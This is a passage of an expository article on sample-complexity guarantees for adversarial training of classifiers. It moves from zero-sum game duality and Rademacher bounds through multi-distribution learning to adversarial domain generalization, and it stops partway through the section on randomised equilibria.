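# How many samples adversarial training needs: guarantees from zero-sum games to neural networks

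## The game behind adversarial training and the parts of a guarantee

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the classifier's answer. During training, a second procedure, the attacker, alters each example to make the classifier perform as badly as possible, and the classifier learns from the altered example instead of the original. This is a zero-sum game because one side's gain is the other's loss. The theory of adversarial training draws on game theory, which studies how opponents choose when each must consider the other's choice, and on statistical learning theory, which studies how well success on a finite sample carries over to new data. The practical question comes from learning theory and is how many examples a learner needs before robustness on the training set is good evidence of robustness on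 new data.

Adversarial training responds to a weakness in neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name "adversarial example" for an image with a change too small to see that alters a network's prediction. The same altered images also tended to fool networks with a different number of layers or networks trained on different data, so the quirks of one training run probably don't explain the failures. The usual illustration, still used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), pairs a photograph of a panda that a network names correctly with one that looks identical to a person but that the network gets wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of networks. That view led them to a fast way of producing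 adversarial examples, and when they trained a network for handwritten digits on such examples, its test error fell.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem in the form that most later theory uses. Let $f$ be a classifier from some class $\mathcal F$, let $\ell$ be a loss, and let $B(x)$ be the perturbation set of the input $x$, meaning the altered inputs that the attacker may substitute for it. For images, $B(x)$ is often the set of all images whose every pixel lies within ε of the original. The learner then wants to solve

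$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F} R(f),\qquad R(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

$R(f)$ is the robust risk, the expected loss when the attacker replaces each input with the worst one in its perturbation set. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $R(f)$ is the share of inputs for which some allowed perturbation makes the classifier fail. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the learner solves the outer minimization. The learner has only $n$ examples and does not know the data distribution, so it uses the empirical robust risk $R_n(f)$, which is the same worst-case loss averaged over the sample.

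In practice, training alternates between searching for a damaging alteration of each example in a new batch, against the current network, and adjusting the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered batch. The fastest search takes one step, shifting every pixel by ε in the direction that the gradient indicates will raise the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back into $B(x)$ whenever a step moves it outside.

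Neither search is proven to find the maximum. Mądry and colleagues started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods find about the highest loss they can reach. As they acknowledged, it doesn't rule out an isolated input elsewhere in the set with a much higher loss. Many theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming an exact attacker, which always finds the worst input. A real attacker leaves an attack gap, which is the true worst-case loss minus the loss it achieves on the same classifier and the same inputs.

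### Why it matters who commits first

The minimum in the formula is outside the maximum, so the classifier commits first and the attacker responds. A very small game shows how much this order matters.

In a simple example, a single input lies at 0 on a line and has the label +1. The attacker may move it to −1 or +1. The learner can choose between two classifiers, one that errs at −1 and one that errs at +1.

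| Loss | Attacker moves the input to −1 | Attacker moves the input to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier $h_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier $h_2$ | 0 | 1 |

If the learner commits to one classifier first, the attacker picks the point where that classifier errs, and the loss is 1. If the attacker commits to one move first, the learner picks the classifier that makes no error on it, and the loss is 0. The difference between these two losses, here 1, is the duality gap.

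The duality gap disappears when both players can randomise. Suppose the learner uses $h_1$ with probability $p$ and $h_2$ otherwise. Moving the input to −1 succeeds with probability $p$, and moving it to +1 succeeds with probability $1-p$, so an attacker who knows $p$ can achieve the larger of the two. The learner does best with $p=1/2$, which limits the expected loss to 1/2. Similarly, an attacker who chooses between the two points with a fair coin guarantees an expected loss of at least 1/2 whatever the learner does. The expected loss under optimal play is therefore 1/2 whichever player moves first.

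Randomizing helps only if the attacker cannot see the outcome of the toss before it moves, though it may know the learner's probabilities. If a developer draws one of the two classifiers at random and leaves it in place, an attacker who can probe the installed system faces a single fixed classifier, and the loss is 1 again.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomising closes the gap in every finite game of this kind. In the notation of Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, let $M$ be a table of losses, with a row for each of the learner's moves and a column for each of the attacker's. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over moves; write $P$ for the learner's and $Q$ for the attacker's, and $M(P,Q)$ for the expected loss. Then

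$$\min_P\max_Q M(P,Q)=\max_Q\min_P M(P,Q)=v.$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game. The right-hand side cannot exceed the left because whoever moves last has more information. By the theorem, this advantage vanishes once both players may randomise, which Freund and Schapire prove by letting a learner play the game repeatedly. The learner therefore has a mixed strategy that loses at most $v$ on average against any attack, and the attacker has one that inflicts an average loss of at least $v$ on any learner. These two strategies form an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

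The theorem requires a finite table, but real attackers choose from a continuum of altered images and real learners from a continuum of weights. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves the equality for this setting under conditions on the loss. It also includes the two-classifier example, with its signs mirrored, in a complete classification task. Half of the data are at 0 with one label, and a quarter each are at −1 and +1 with the opposite label. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. Each of two simple classifiers errs on a quarter of the unaltered data and on all of the data under attack. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss keeps the error on unaltered data at a quarter and lowers the error under attack to three quarters. The attacker still fools both classifiers on the points at −1 and +1 by moving them to 0,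 but it fails half the time on the points that start at 0.

In this example, a learner that always refits to the attacker's latest move can record a loss of 0 at every step of training, even though every classifier it could stop with has a robust risk of 1. When the attacker goes to −1, the learner switches to $h_2$. When the attacker then goes to +1, the learner switches back to $h_1$, and the cycle repeats. The recorded losses are 0 because the learner chooses its classifier after seeing the attack, but once a network is in use, the attacker chooses after seeing the network. A useful guarantee must therefore concern the robust risk, where the maximum over attacks is on the inside, taken after the classifier is fixed.

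### Measuring what a sample can establish

The game so far assumes that the learner knows the data distribution. With only a finite sample, the relevant quantity is the sample complexity of a class, which is the number of examples that suffices for the learner's error to exceed a target by at most ε, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample. The target is usually the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves. This ε is unrelated to the attacker's radius, for which the literature uses the same letter.

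Learning a cut-off on a line is an easy first case. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) shows that $\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough if some cut-off labels every point correctly. The learner's error can exceed ε only if there are no examples in one of two slices of probability ε, one directly to the left of the true cut-off and the other directly to the right. With n examples, each slice is empty with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. For ε = 10% and δ = 5%, 37 examples are enough.

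For richer classes, the sample complexity depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs that label everything on their left 1 have VC dimension 1, because none can label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1. Intervals have VC dimension 2, and straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. If a class has VC dimension $d$ and may contain no perfect classifier, the required sample size is, up to constant factors, $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the tolerated error quadruples the data required. The number of adjustable parameters can be a poor guide to $d$. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a class of sine waves with one adjustable frequency whose VC dimension is infinite, so no finite sample is enough.

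VC dimension takes no notice of which data actually turned up. Rademacher complexity does. Attach to each of the $n$ examples $z_i$ a random sign $\sigma_i$, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ask how well the best function $g$ in a class $\mathcal G$ can line up with those signs:

$$\mathcal R_S(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\Big].$$

A class with one function scores 0, since a fixed function cannot adapt to random signs. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample scores 1. Such a class will also fit accidents of the sample, so its training loss is poor evidence of its performance on new data.

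Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, turned this idea into general risk bounds. In the standard form, for losses between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every function $g$ in the class at once:

$$\mathbb E[g(z)]\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(z_i)+2\,\mathcal R_S(\mathcal G)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound must hold for every classifier in the class at once because the learner chooses its classifier after seeing the data, and a bound for one classifier named in advance would not cover that choice. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* contains a short proof. Changing one example has little effect on the largest gap in the class between expected and average loss, so that gap stays close to its mean. To bound the mean, the proof replaces the expected loss with the average loss on a second,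 fresh sample. Randomly swapping matched examples between the two samples leaves the mean unchanged, and these swaps correspond exactly to the random signs in the definition of Rademacher complexity.

For example, with 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the complexity term is at most 3.7 percentage points and the confidence term is 4.1, so true error exceeds training error by at most 7.8 points for all 1,000 classifiers. Both terms shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times the data reduces the total to 0.8 points.

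Most interesting function classes are infinite, but the covering number lets us treat them as if they were finite. It is the number of functions needed to come within a given distance of every function in the class. For example, the five constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover all constant functions with values between 0 and 1 at a distance of 0.1. A bound on the covering number gives a bound on the Rademacher complexity, and this is often the easier way to get one when the complexity cannot be calculated directly.

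The general bound applies to any bounded losses, including the worst-case losses under attack, $\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)$. The Rademacher complexity of these losses is called the adversarial Rademacher complexity, and it bounds the robust generalization gap, which is robust risk minus empirical robust risk. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) set out this step in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* and explain why the adversarial complexity is still hard to bound. The maximum is inside the sum, and the altered inputs depend on the classifier being studied, so bounds for ordinary losses do not carry over directly.

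### Where the error of a trained classifier comes from

The robust generalization gap is one part of a guarantee. To find the others, let $\hat f$ be the classifier that training produces and $f^*$ the classifier in the class with the lowest robust risk. Write $R_n^A(f)$ for the average training loss of $f$ when the attacker actually used, $A$, alters the inputs. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives an identity:

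$$\begin{aligned}R(\hat f)-R(f^*)={}&\big(R(\hat f)-R_n(\hat f)\big)+\big(R_n(\hat f)-R_n^A(\hat f)\big)+\big(R_n^A(\hat f)-R_n^A(f^*)\big)\\&+\big(R_n^A(f^*)-R_n(f^*)\big)+\big(R_n(f^*)-R(f^*)\big).\end{aligned}$$

From left to right, the brackets on the first line are the robust generalization gap of the trained classifier $\hat f$, its attack gap on the training set, and its training loss (the loss that training actually minimised) minus that of $f^*$. The last bracket is at most the optimization error, which is the training loss of $\hat f$ minus the lowest training loss in the class.

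On the second line, the difference between $R_n^A(f^*)$ and $R_n(f^*)$ is never positive. The attacker has to choose from the perturbation set, and no choice from the set does more damage than the worst one. An upper bound can drop this term. What remains is the sampling error at $f^*$, meaning the amount by which the sample happens to make the best classifier look worse than it is. Since $f^*$ does not depend on the sample, this error involves no measure of complexity. With 10,000 examples it stays below 1.2 points with probability 95%. The result is

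$$\begin{aligned}\text{excess robust risk}\le{}&\text{robust generalization gap}+\text{attack gap at }\hat f\\&+\text{optimization error}+\text{sampling error at }f^*.\end{aligned}$$

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the same technique for ordinary learning, where there is no attacker and the learner minimises its training loss exactly, so only the generalization gap and the sampling error remain.

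The attack gap matters for the trained classifier but not for the best one, as adding a third classifier, $h_3$, to the two-classifier game shows. Suppose $h_3$ is right at both points, and the attacker is weak and only ever tries +1. Then $h_3$ has a training loss of 0, and so does $h_1$, because its only error is at −1. Training therefore has no reason to prefer $h_3$. If it returns $h_1$, the training loss is 0 but the robust risk is 1, and the attack gap of $h_1$ accounts for all of that risk. In general, a weak attacker can only underestimate the best classifier's loss, which does no harm because it lowers the loss that the trained classifier has to match.

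For a more ordinary example, suppose training ends with 10% error under the attacker used. An exhaustive search would break 15% of the training inputs, so the attack gap is 5 points. It would break 35% of fresh inputs, so the robust generalization gap is 20 points. The robust risk is therefore 10 + 5 + 20 = 35%, but the developer sees only the 10% in the training log. A separate test set closes only part of this gap. If an evaluator runs the same attack on fresh inputs and it again falls 5 points short of an exhaustive search, the evaluator will report 30%.

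A generalization gap of 20 points is realistic. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Xiao and colleagues cite methods from 2020 and 2021 that reached about 80% accuracy under attack on the training set and about 60% on the test set. More examples can narrow this gap, but they don't reduce the 5 points that the attacker missed, because the sample size enters the inequality only through the generalization gap and the sampling error. Closing the attack gap requires a better attacker or a proof that the current one is good enough.

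## An attacker who chooses among finitely many distributions

The attack gap disappears when the attacker has only a short list of options, because the learner can try them all. Suppose the attacker has $k$ fixed ways to alter the data, such as 50 attack programs written in advance. Each one turns the original data into a new distribution, giving $D_1,\dots,D_k$, and the attacker picks the distribution on which the classifier does worst. The worst-case loss is then the largest of $k$ error rates. The remaining statistical problem is how many examples the learner needs to find a classifier that keeps this loss low.

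### A stable classifier can be a poor one

One natural aim for training is a classifier that stays the same when the learner refits it to the examples its own attacker produces. Such a classifier exists under fairly mild conditions. Let the weights $w$ range over a compact convex set $W$, and let the loss be continuous, and convex in $w$. Let the attacker answer each $w$ with a probability distribution $A(w)$ over labelled examples that changes continuously with $w$. The best refits to the attack on $w$ are

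$$b(w)=\arg\min_{w'\in W}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim A(w)}\big[\ell(x,y,w')\big].$$

An average of convex losses is convex, so $b(w)$ is a convex set. By Berge's maximum theorem, it is also compact, and if a sequence of weights and a sequence of corresponding best refits both converge, the limit of the refits is a best refit to the limit of the weights. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore gives a $w^*$ that belongs to $b(w^*)$.

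The argument gives no efficient way to find $w^*$, and $w^*$ need not have a low loss. For example, suppose the learner picks a number $w$ between 0 and 1, the attacker answers with $x=(1+w)/2$, and the loss is $(w-x)^2+x$. For any given $x$ the best choice is $w=x$, so the only fixed point is $w=1$, where the loss is 1. At $w=0$ the loss is only 3/4, because the attacker answers with an easier example, $x=1/2$. But $w=0$ is not a fixed point, since $w=1/2$ has a lower loss on that example.

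This can happen because the fixed-point argument allows any continuous attacker, including one that doesn't maximise the loss. It can't happen in a zero-sum game, because the learner's part of an equilibrium always minimises the worst-case loss. When both players have finitely many moves, a linear program finds such an equilibrium. This suggests drawing a sample from each $D_i$, treating the samples as the whole distributions, and solving the resulting game. The method works only if a strategy that is optimal against the samples is nearly optimal against the distributions.

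### Solving the game on samples

For classes of finite VC dimension $d$, a basic version of this result takes one line to prove. Write $L_i(f)$ for the error of $f$ on $D_i$, $\hat L_i(f)$ for its error on the sample from $D_i$, and OPT for the lowest worst-case error in the class, $\min_f\max_i L_i(f)$, which some classifier $f^*$ attains. Suppose every sample error is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true error, for all classifiers and all $k$ distributions at once. If $\hat f$ minimises the largest sample error, then

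$$\max_i L_i(\hat f)\le\max_i\hat L_i(\hat f)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\le\max_i\hat L_i(f^*)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\le\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon.$$

The same steps work for mixed strategies, because the error of a mixture is an average of errors.

This requires about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples from every distribution, or $kd/\varepsilon^2$ in total. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, notes that this many examples are both necessary and sufficient for uniform accuracy of this kind. A cleverer analysis of the same data would not reduce the number much, because, as Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) point out in *Open Problem*, a lower bound of the same order applies whenever the learner must use samples fixed in advance.

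Multi-distribution learning drops that restriction. The learner may decide after each example which distribution to sample next, and it must output a classifier, possibly randomized, whose largest expected error across the $k$ distributions is at most OPT + ε. The sample complexity is the total number of examples drawn from all $k$ distributions. The framework also covers problems without an attacker, such as training one model for several hospitals or keeping a model's error low in every group of a population.

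### Repeated play between two no-regret players

Nearly all algorithms for this problem play the game repeatedly. In round $t$, the attacker puts weights $q_t(1),\dots,q_t(k)$ on the distributions, and the learner picks a classifier $f_t$. Both players use no-regret algorithms to make these choices. The average loss of a no-regret algorithm approaches that of the best single decision in hindsight, whatever the opponent does.

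The attacker's usual rule is Hedge. It starts with equal weights and shifts weight towards the distributions on which the learner has just done badly:

$$q_{t+1}(i)\propto q_t(i)\,e^{\eta L_i(f_t)}.$$

The step size η controls how fast the weights move. To see why Hedge has low regret, let $S_t$ be the sum over all $i$ of $e^{\eta(L_i(f_1)+\dots+L_i(f_{t-1}))}$, so that $S_1=k$. Write $L_q(f)$ for the error of $f$ on the mixture with weights $q$. Because $e^z\le1+z+z^2$ for $z$ between 0 and 1, each round multiplies $S_t$ by at most $e^{\eta L_{q_t}(f_t)+\eta^2}$. After $T$ rounds the sum is still at least as large as each of its terms. Taking logarithms gives, for every $i$,

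$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_i(f_t)\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_{q_t}(f_t)+\frac{\ln k}{\eta T}+\eta.$$

With $\eta=\sqrt{\ln k/T}$ the last two terms add up to $2\sqrt{\ln k/T}$. For 50 distributions, 25,000 rounds bring this down to 2.5 percentage points.

Now let $r_A$ and $r_L$ be the average regrets of the attacker and the learner, and let $\bar q$ be the average of the attacker's weights over all rounds. Then

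$$\max_i\frac1T\sum_t L_i(f_t)\le\frac1T\sum_t L_{q_t}(f_t)+r_A\le\min_f L_{\bar q}(f)+r_A+r_L\le\mathrm{OPT}+r_A+r_L.$$

The first inequality is the attacker's regret bound and the second is the learner's. The third holds because a classifier's error on a mixture is at most its error on the worst distribution. The quantity on the left is the largest expected error of a learner that picks one of $f_1,\dots,f_T$ at random, so this learner is near-optimal.

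The chain also shows that average play is an approximate equilibrium. The error of this random classifier against $\bar q$ lies between $\min_f L_{\bar q}(f)$ and the left side of the chain, which differ by at most $r_A+r_L$. Therefore, neither player can gain more than $r_A+r_L$ by changing strategy while the other's strategy stays fixed.

The training loss of 0 in the earlier two-classifier game was misleading because the attacker had high regret. It would have inflicted an average loss of 1/2 by staying at either point. If the attacker instead uses Hedge with a small step size, its weights stay near one half each, so the learner's recorded loss stays near the value of the game.

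### How many examples the players need

In practice neither player knows the true errors, so both have to estimate them from examples. The learner needs the error of every classifier on the current mixture, and a single example from that mixture gives an unbiased estimate for all of them. The attacker needs the error of the current classifier on every distribution, which takes $k$ examples. *On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) exploits this difference by having the attacker draw one example from each distribution and reuse the batch for $k$ rounds, so the two players together use about two examples per round. For a finite class $\mathcal F$, the total is of order $(\log|\mathcal F|+k\log(k/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, where the term for the number of distributions is added to $\log|\mathcal F|$ rather than multiplying it.

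Haghtalab and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which for VC classes is of order $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$. Learning even one distribution takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Checking each of the $k$ distributions accounts for the $k/\varepsilon^2$ term, since it takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples to notice that an error rate is $\varepsilon$ too high.

Infinite classes were harder. To run Hedge over classifiers, the learner needs a finite list of them, and building a suitable list from samples of every distribution added $dk/\varepsilon$ to the bound. Awasthi and colleagues avoided the list by fitting a new classifier in each round, but their algorithm drew about $d/\varepsilon^2$ fresh examples in each of about $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. They posed the remaining gap as an open problem in 2023. Peng closed it that year up to a factor that grows more slowly than any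 power of $k/\varepsilon$. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) independently closed it up to logarithmic factors.

| Result | Order of examples, without logarithms | $d=100$, $k=50$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal samples from each distribution | $kd/\varepsilon^2$ | 2,000,000 |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2+dk/\varepsilon$ | 160,000 |
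| Awasthi and colleagues | $d/\varepsilon^4+k/\varepsilon^2$ | 16,020,000 |
| Peng | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2\cdot(k/\varepsilon)^{o(1)}$ | 60,000 times the extra factor |
| Zhang and colleagues | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 60,000 |
| Lower bound | $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ | 60,000 |

One distribution alone would cost $d/\varepsilon^2$, or 40,000, so on this count robustness to the other 49 costs only half as much again.

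Peng's method uses the fact that Hedge needs fewer rounds when the losses span a narrower range. A cruder version of the algorithm, with accuracy $\sqrt\varepsilon$, first ensures that no distribution has an error much above OPT. A filter on the classifiers then makes it safe to round up the very low errors, which narrows the range from below. The total number of samples falls from order $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^3$. Using the improved algorithm in the first step lowers this to $1/\varepsilon^{8/3}$, and repeating the substitution brings the exponent as close to 2 as desired.

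Zhang and colleagues kept the simpler scheme, in which the learner fits the best classifier to the current mixture, but let the learner reuse old examples. Their algorithm keeps a growing dataset in which the number of examples from $D_i$ is proportional to the largest weight $D_i has had so far. If every distribution's weight came near 1 at some point, the total would again be $kd/\varepsilon^2$. The hard part of the proof is showing that this cannot happen. A weight needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to climb from 1/8 to 1/4, and at most eight distributions can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once. The game lasts only about $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and therefore few distributions ever reach a large weight. A refined version of the argument handles smaller weights.

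The figure of 60,000 describes how the bound scales and is not a usable sample size. With the constants in the published algorithm and δ = 5%, the first round alone would draw about 35 trillion examples in this case. The Rademacher bound from the previous section guarantees that equal sampling works with about 1.2 million examples per distribution, or 60 million in all. Equal sampling therefore has a much better explicit guarantee at this problem size. The constants in the adaptive algorithm were probably chosen to keep the proof simple, and a tighter analysis could change the comparison.

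### What adaptive sampling buys, and how many rounds it takes

Adaptive sampling saves data because the learner doesn't know beforehand which distributions are hard. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) gives an example that isolates this effect. Inputs are strings of bits, and the correct label is an unknown linear function of those bits. Each distribution covers its own small part of the input space, and the learner can't use examples from one part to learn about the others.

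To put numbers on the construction, take 100 distributions. One of them needs 1,000 examples, ten need 100 each, and the other 89 need 10 each. From the first few examples the learner can tell whether a distribution is one of the easy ones, but it cannot tell the hard ones apart. Leaving constants aside:

- A learner with one round must draw 1,000 examples from every distribution, which makes 100,000.
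- A learner with two rounds can draw 10 from each, then 1,000 from each of the 11 that remain unsolved, which makes 12,000. Starting with 100 from each costs 11,000.
- A learner with three rounds draws 10 from each, then 100 from each of the remaining 11, then 1,000 from the last. The total is 3,100.

When some classifier in the class makes no errors, the same authors proved that learning in $r$ rounds requires roughly $d\,k^{c/r}/\varepsilon$ examples, with $c$ between 1 and 2. About $\log k$ rounds suffice for the best possible rate, and three rounds reduce the factor $k$ to $\sqrt k$. Their algorithm is a form of boosting that raises the weight of each distribution on which the latest classifier failed.

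When no classifier is perfect, the known algorithms need more rounds, and each round requires going back to collect more data. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm takes about $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is roughly 1,600 for $k=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, ignoring constants. The 2025 paper reduces this to about $\sqrt k$ rounds, up to logarithms, without increasing the order of the sample size. It is not known whether far fewer rounds would be enough. The paper also proves that a number of rounds polynomial in $k$ is unavoidable in an abstract optimization problem that captures most existing algorithms, so a large improvement would need a different method.

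When a perfect classifier exists, the dependence on ε also improves from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$. In learning from a single distribution, this faster rate still holds under moderate label noise. With several distributions, it generally doesn't. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, showed that even constant noise levels make the required number of samples scale as $k/\varepsilon^2$ unless the learner treats each distribution separately. They allowed a different classifier for each distribution, but certifying that each one is near-optimal still took many samples.

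### Why the output is a mixture of classifiers

Repeated play produces a list of classifiers and a guarantee about their average error. A single classifier drawn from the list can do much worse than that average, a weakness the coin-toss game also had. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with $k$ inputs, all labeled +1, and $k$ classifiers, where the $i$-th classifier errs only on the $i$-th input. The distribution $D_i$ always returns the $i$-th input. A uniform mixture of the classifiers has an error of $1/k$ on every distribution, but the $i$-th classifier alone has an error of 1 on $D_i$.

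A majority vote over the list solves this example when $k$ is at least 3. In general, the vote can have up to twice the mixture's error, because whenever the vote is wrong on an input, at least half of the mixture is wrong there too. Haghtalab and colleagues use this method to obtain a single classifier with a worst-case error of at most 2·OPT + ε. The factor of two has no effect when OPT is 0, but it raises the bound to 40% + ε when OPT is 20%.

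Zhang and colleagues proved that if the learner must output one classifier from the original class, some problems require about $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples even with adaptive sampling, which is again 2,000,000 in the running example. A deterministic classifier from outside the class might need fewer examples, but Larsen and colleagues used a reduction from a balancing problem to show that computing one is hard. Given a table of zeros and ones, the task is to assign +1 or −1 to each column so that the ones in every row split evenly between the two signs. For each row, they define two distributions over the same inputs, one with every label +1 and the other with every label −1. Any imbalance in a row pushes the error on one of its two distributions above 1/2, while tossing a coin at every input gives an error of exactly 1/2 on both. An efficient learner with deterministic output would therefore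 solve a problem that is NP-hard even to approximate.

The construction depends on the same input having different labels under different distributions. If the chance of each label given the input is the same under every distribution, Larsen and colleagues can convert a mixture into a single classifier using about $k/\varepsilon^2$ extra examples. For each input, they independently draw one classifier from the mixture and always use its answer. Errors then average out across inputs, except on high-probability inputs, which the algorithm finds by sampling and treats separately. Their theorem assumes a finite set of inputs, which is a mild restriction for anything stored on a computer.

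Attacks can easily violate this condition. In the previous section's example, with data at −1, 0 and +1, an attack that moves the outer points to 0 gives the input 0 a label it never has in the unaltered data. Such collisions matter a great deal when the attacker can choose a separate move for each input, as the next section allows.

### A domain from which nobody drew a sample

All these guarantees assume that the attacker chooses from the list, but a real attacker may use a method that the developer never saw. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) studies this situation under the name adversarial domain generalization. Its motivating example is a diagnostic tool trained on data from $k$ large hospitals and then used in a rural clinic with no data of its own. A domain is a joint distribution of patient records and diagnoses, and an adversary picks both the $k$ source domains and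 the target domain.

Without a link between the sources and the target, no learner can guarantee a low error on the target. If the hospitals are all alike and the clinic is very different, the hospital data don't contain the information needed to classify well at the clinic. The paper therefore sets a weaker goal. It assumes that some classifier in the class has an error of at most α on every source, and it considers all classifiers whose error is at most β on every source, for some β above α. The learner's error on the target must be at most ε higher than the largest target error among these classifiers.

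Even this modest goal costs, up to logarithms,

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\cdot k\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)$$

examples in the worst case, however adaptively the learner samples. With α = 5%, β = 10%, $d=100$ and $k=50$, the leading part is 200,000.

The proof of the lower bound places one good classifier among many that look almost as good. Every input is a string of bits, and each classifier reads one bit and reports it as the label. One special bit has an error of α on every source. The others are divided into $k$ blocks, one for each source, and the bits in a block have an error slightly above β on that block's source and α on the others. Only the special bit therefore qualifies for the collection. On the target, the special bit is always right and every other bit is right half the time, so a learner with a low target error must have identified the special bit. To rule out a block,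 the learner needs examples from that block's source, and those examples don't help rule out the other blocks. It therefore needs a full-sized sample from each of the $k$ sources.

This differs from multi-distribution learning, where the learner only has to do well on the sources. Such a learner could output a majority vote over many bits without ever finding out which one is special. Dwork and colleagues show that on the order of $k+d$ samples are again enough if the class contains all majority votes of its own members and β is more than twice α.

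Relaxing the collection slightly, to admit classifiers that exceed β on a fraction γ of the sources, also replaces the factor $k$ with $1/\gamma$. For γ = 10%, the leading part in the example falls from 200,000 to 40,000 and does not grow as more hospitals join. The guarantee is weaker because the larger collection can contain worse classifiers. A developer also has to believe that a classifier that exceeds β at one hospital in ten is still a sensible guide to the clinic.

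The guarantees are better when the domains are drawn at random from a larger population instead of chosen by an adversary. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) characterises the number of domains a learner must then see by the domain shattering dimension, an analogue of VC dimension for domains. For constant error levels, the 2026 paper reduces the number of labelled examples in that setting from order $kd$ to order $d$, although the learner still needs access to enough domains.

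A few labelled examples from the target do not help in the worst case. Dwork and colleagues proved that the lower bound on source data holds until the learner has about $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ target examples, which is roughly 40,000 for $d=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. With that many, the learner could learn from the target alone.

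## An attacker who may move every input: does the game have an equilibrium?

In adversarial training the attacker may alter each input separately, rather than only choosing from a list of $k$ distributions. The game still has a value under mild conditions if the learner may randomise. The learner doesn't need to randomise when there are two classes and any classifier is allowed.

### Attacks as new data distributions

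Meunier and colleagues describe an attack by the data distribution it produces. Let $D$ be the true distribution of labelled examples. The attacker may replace $D$ with any distribution $Q$ obtained by moving probability mass a distance of at most ε without changing labels. Formally, there must be a joint distribution, called a transport plan, of original examples $(x,y)$ and altered examples $(x',y')$, where $(x,y)$ follows $D$, $(x',y')$ follows $Q$, and with probability 1 both $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$ and $y=y'$. The set of all reachable $Q$, written $\mathcal A_\varepsilon(D)$, is a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which measures the farthest that any mass has to travel. Other work on distributional robustness often limits the average distance instead, which would allow the attacker to move a few inputs very far.

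A transport plan can split the mass at a single input, sending half of it left and half right. Splitting gains nothing against a learner who has already committed, because the attacker may as well send everything to the worst point. Let $P$ be the learner's mixed strategy and $L(P,Q)$ its expected loss on data from $Q$. Meunier and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbb E_{f\sim P}\,\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]=\max_{Q\in\mathcal A_\varepsilon(D)}L(P,Q).$$

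The left side is the robust risk of the mixture, and the right side has the form of a game whose loss is linear in each player's choice. Splitting becomes useful when the attacker commits first, because the classifier could adapt to a predictable move.

### A value for randomised classifiers

Meunier and colleagues' main theorem needs three assumptions. Closed balls in the input space must be compact, as they are in $\mathbb R^d$. The loss must lie between 0 and some fixed bound. And for each classifier the loss must be upper semicontinuous in the input, which means that if inputs converge to a limit, their losses cannot stay above the loss at that limit. The 0-1 loss of a continuous network qualifies if a score of exactly zero counts as an error. Then

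$$\inf_P\max_{Q}L(P,Q)=\max_{Q}\inf_P L(P,Q),$$

so the duality gap is zero. The theorem does not require the loss to be convex, and it covers any number of classes.

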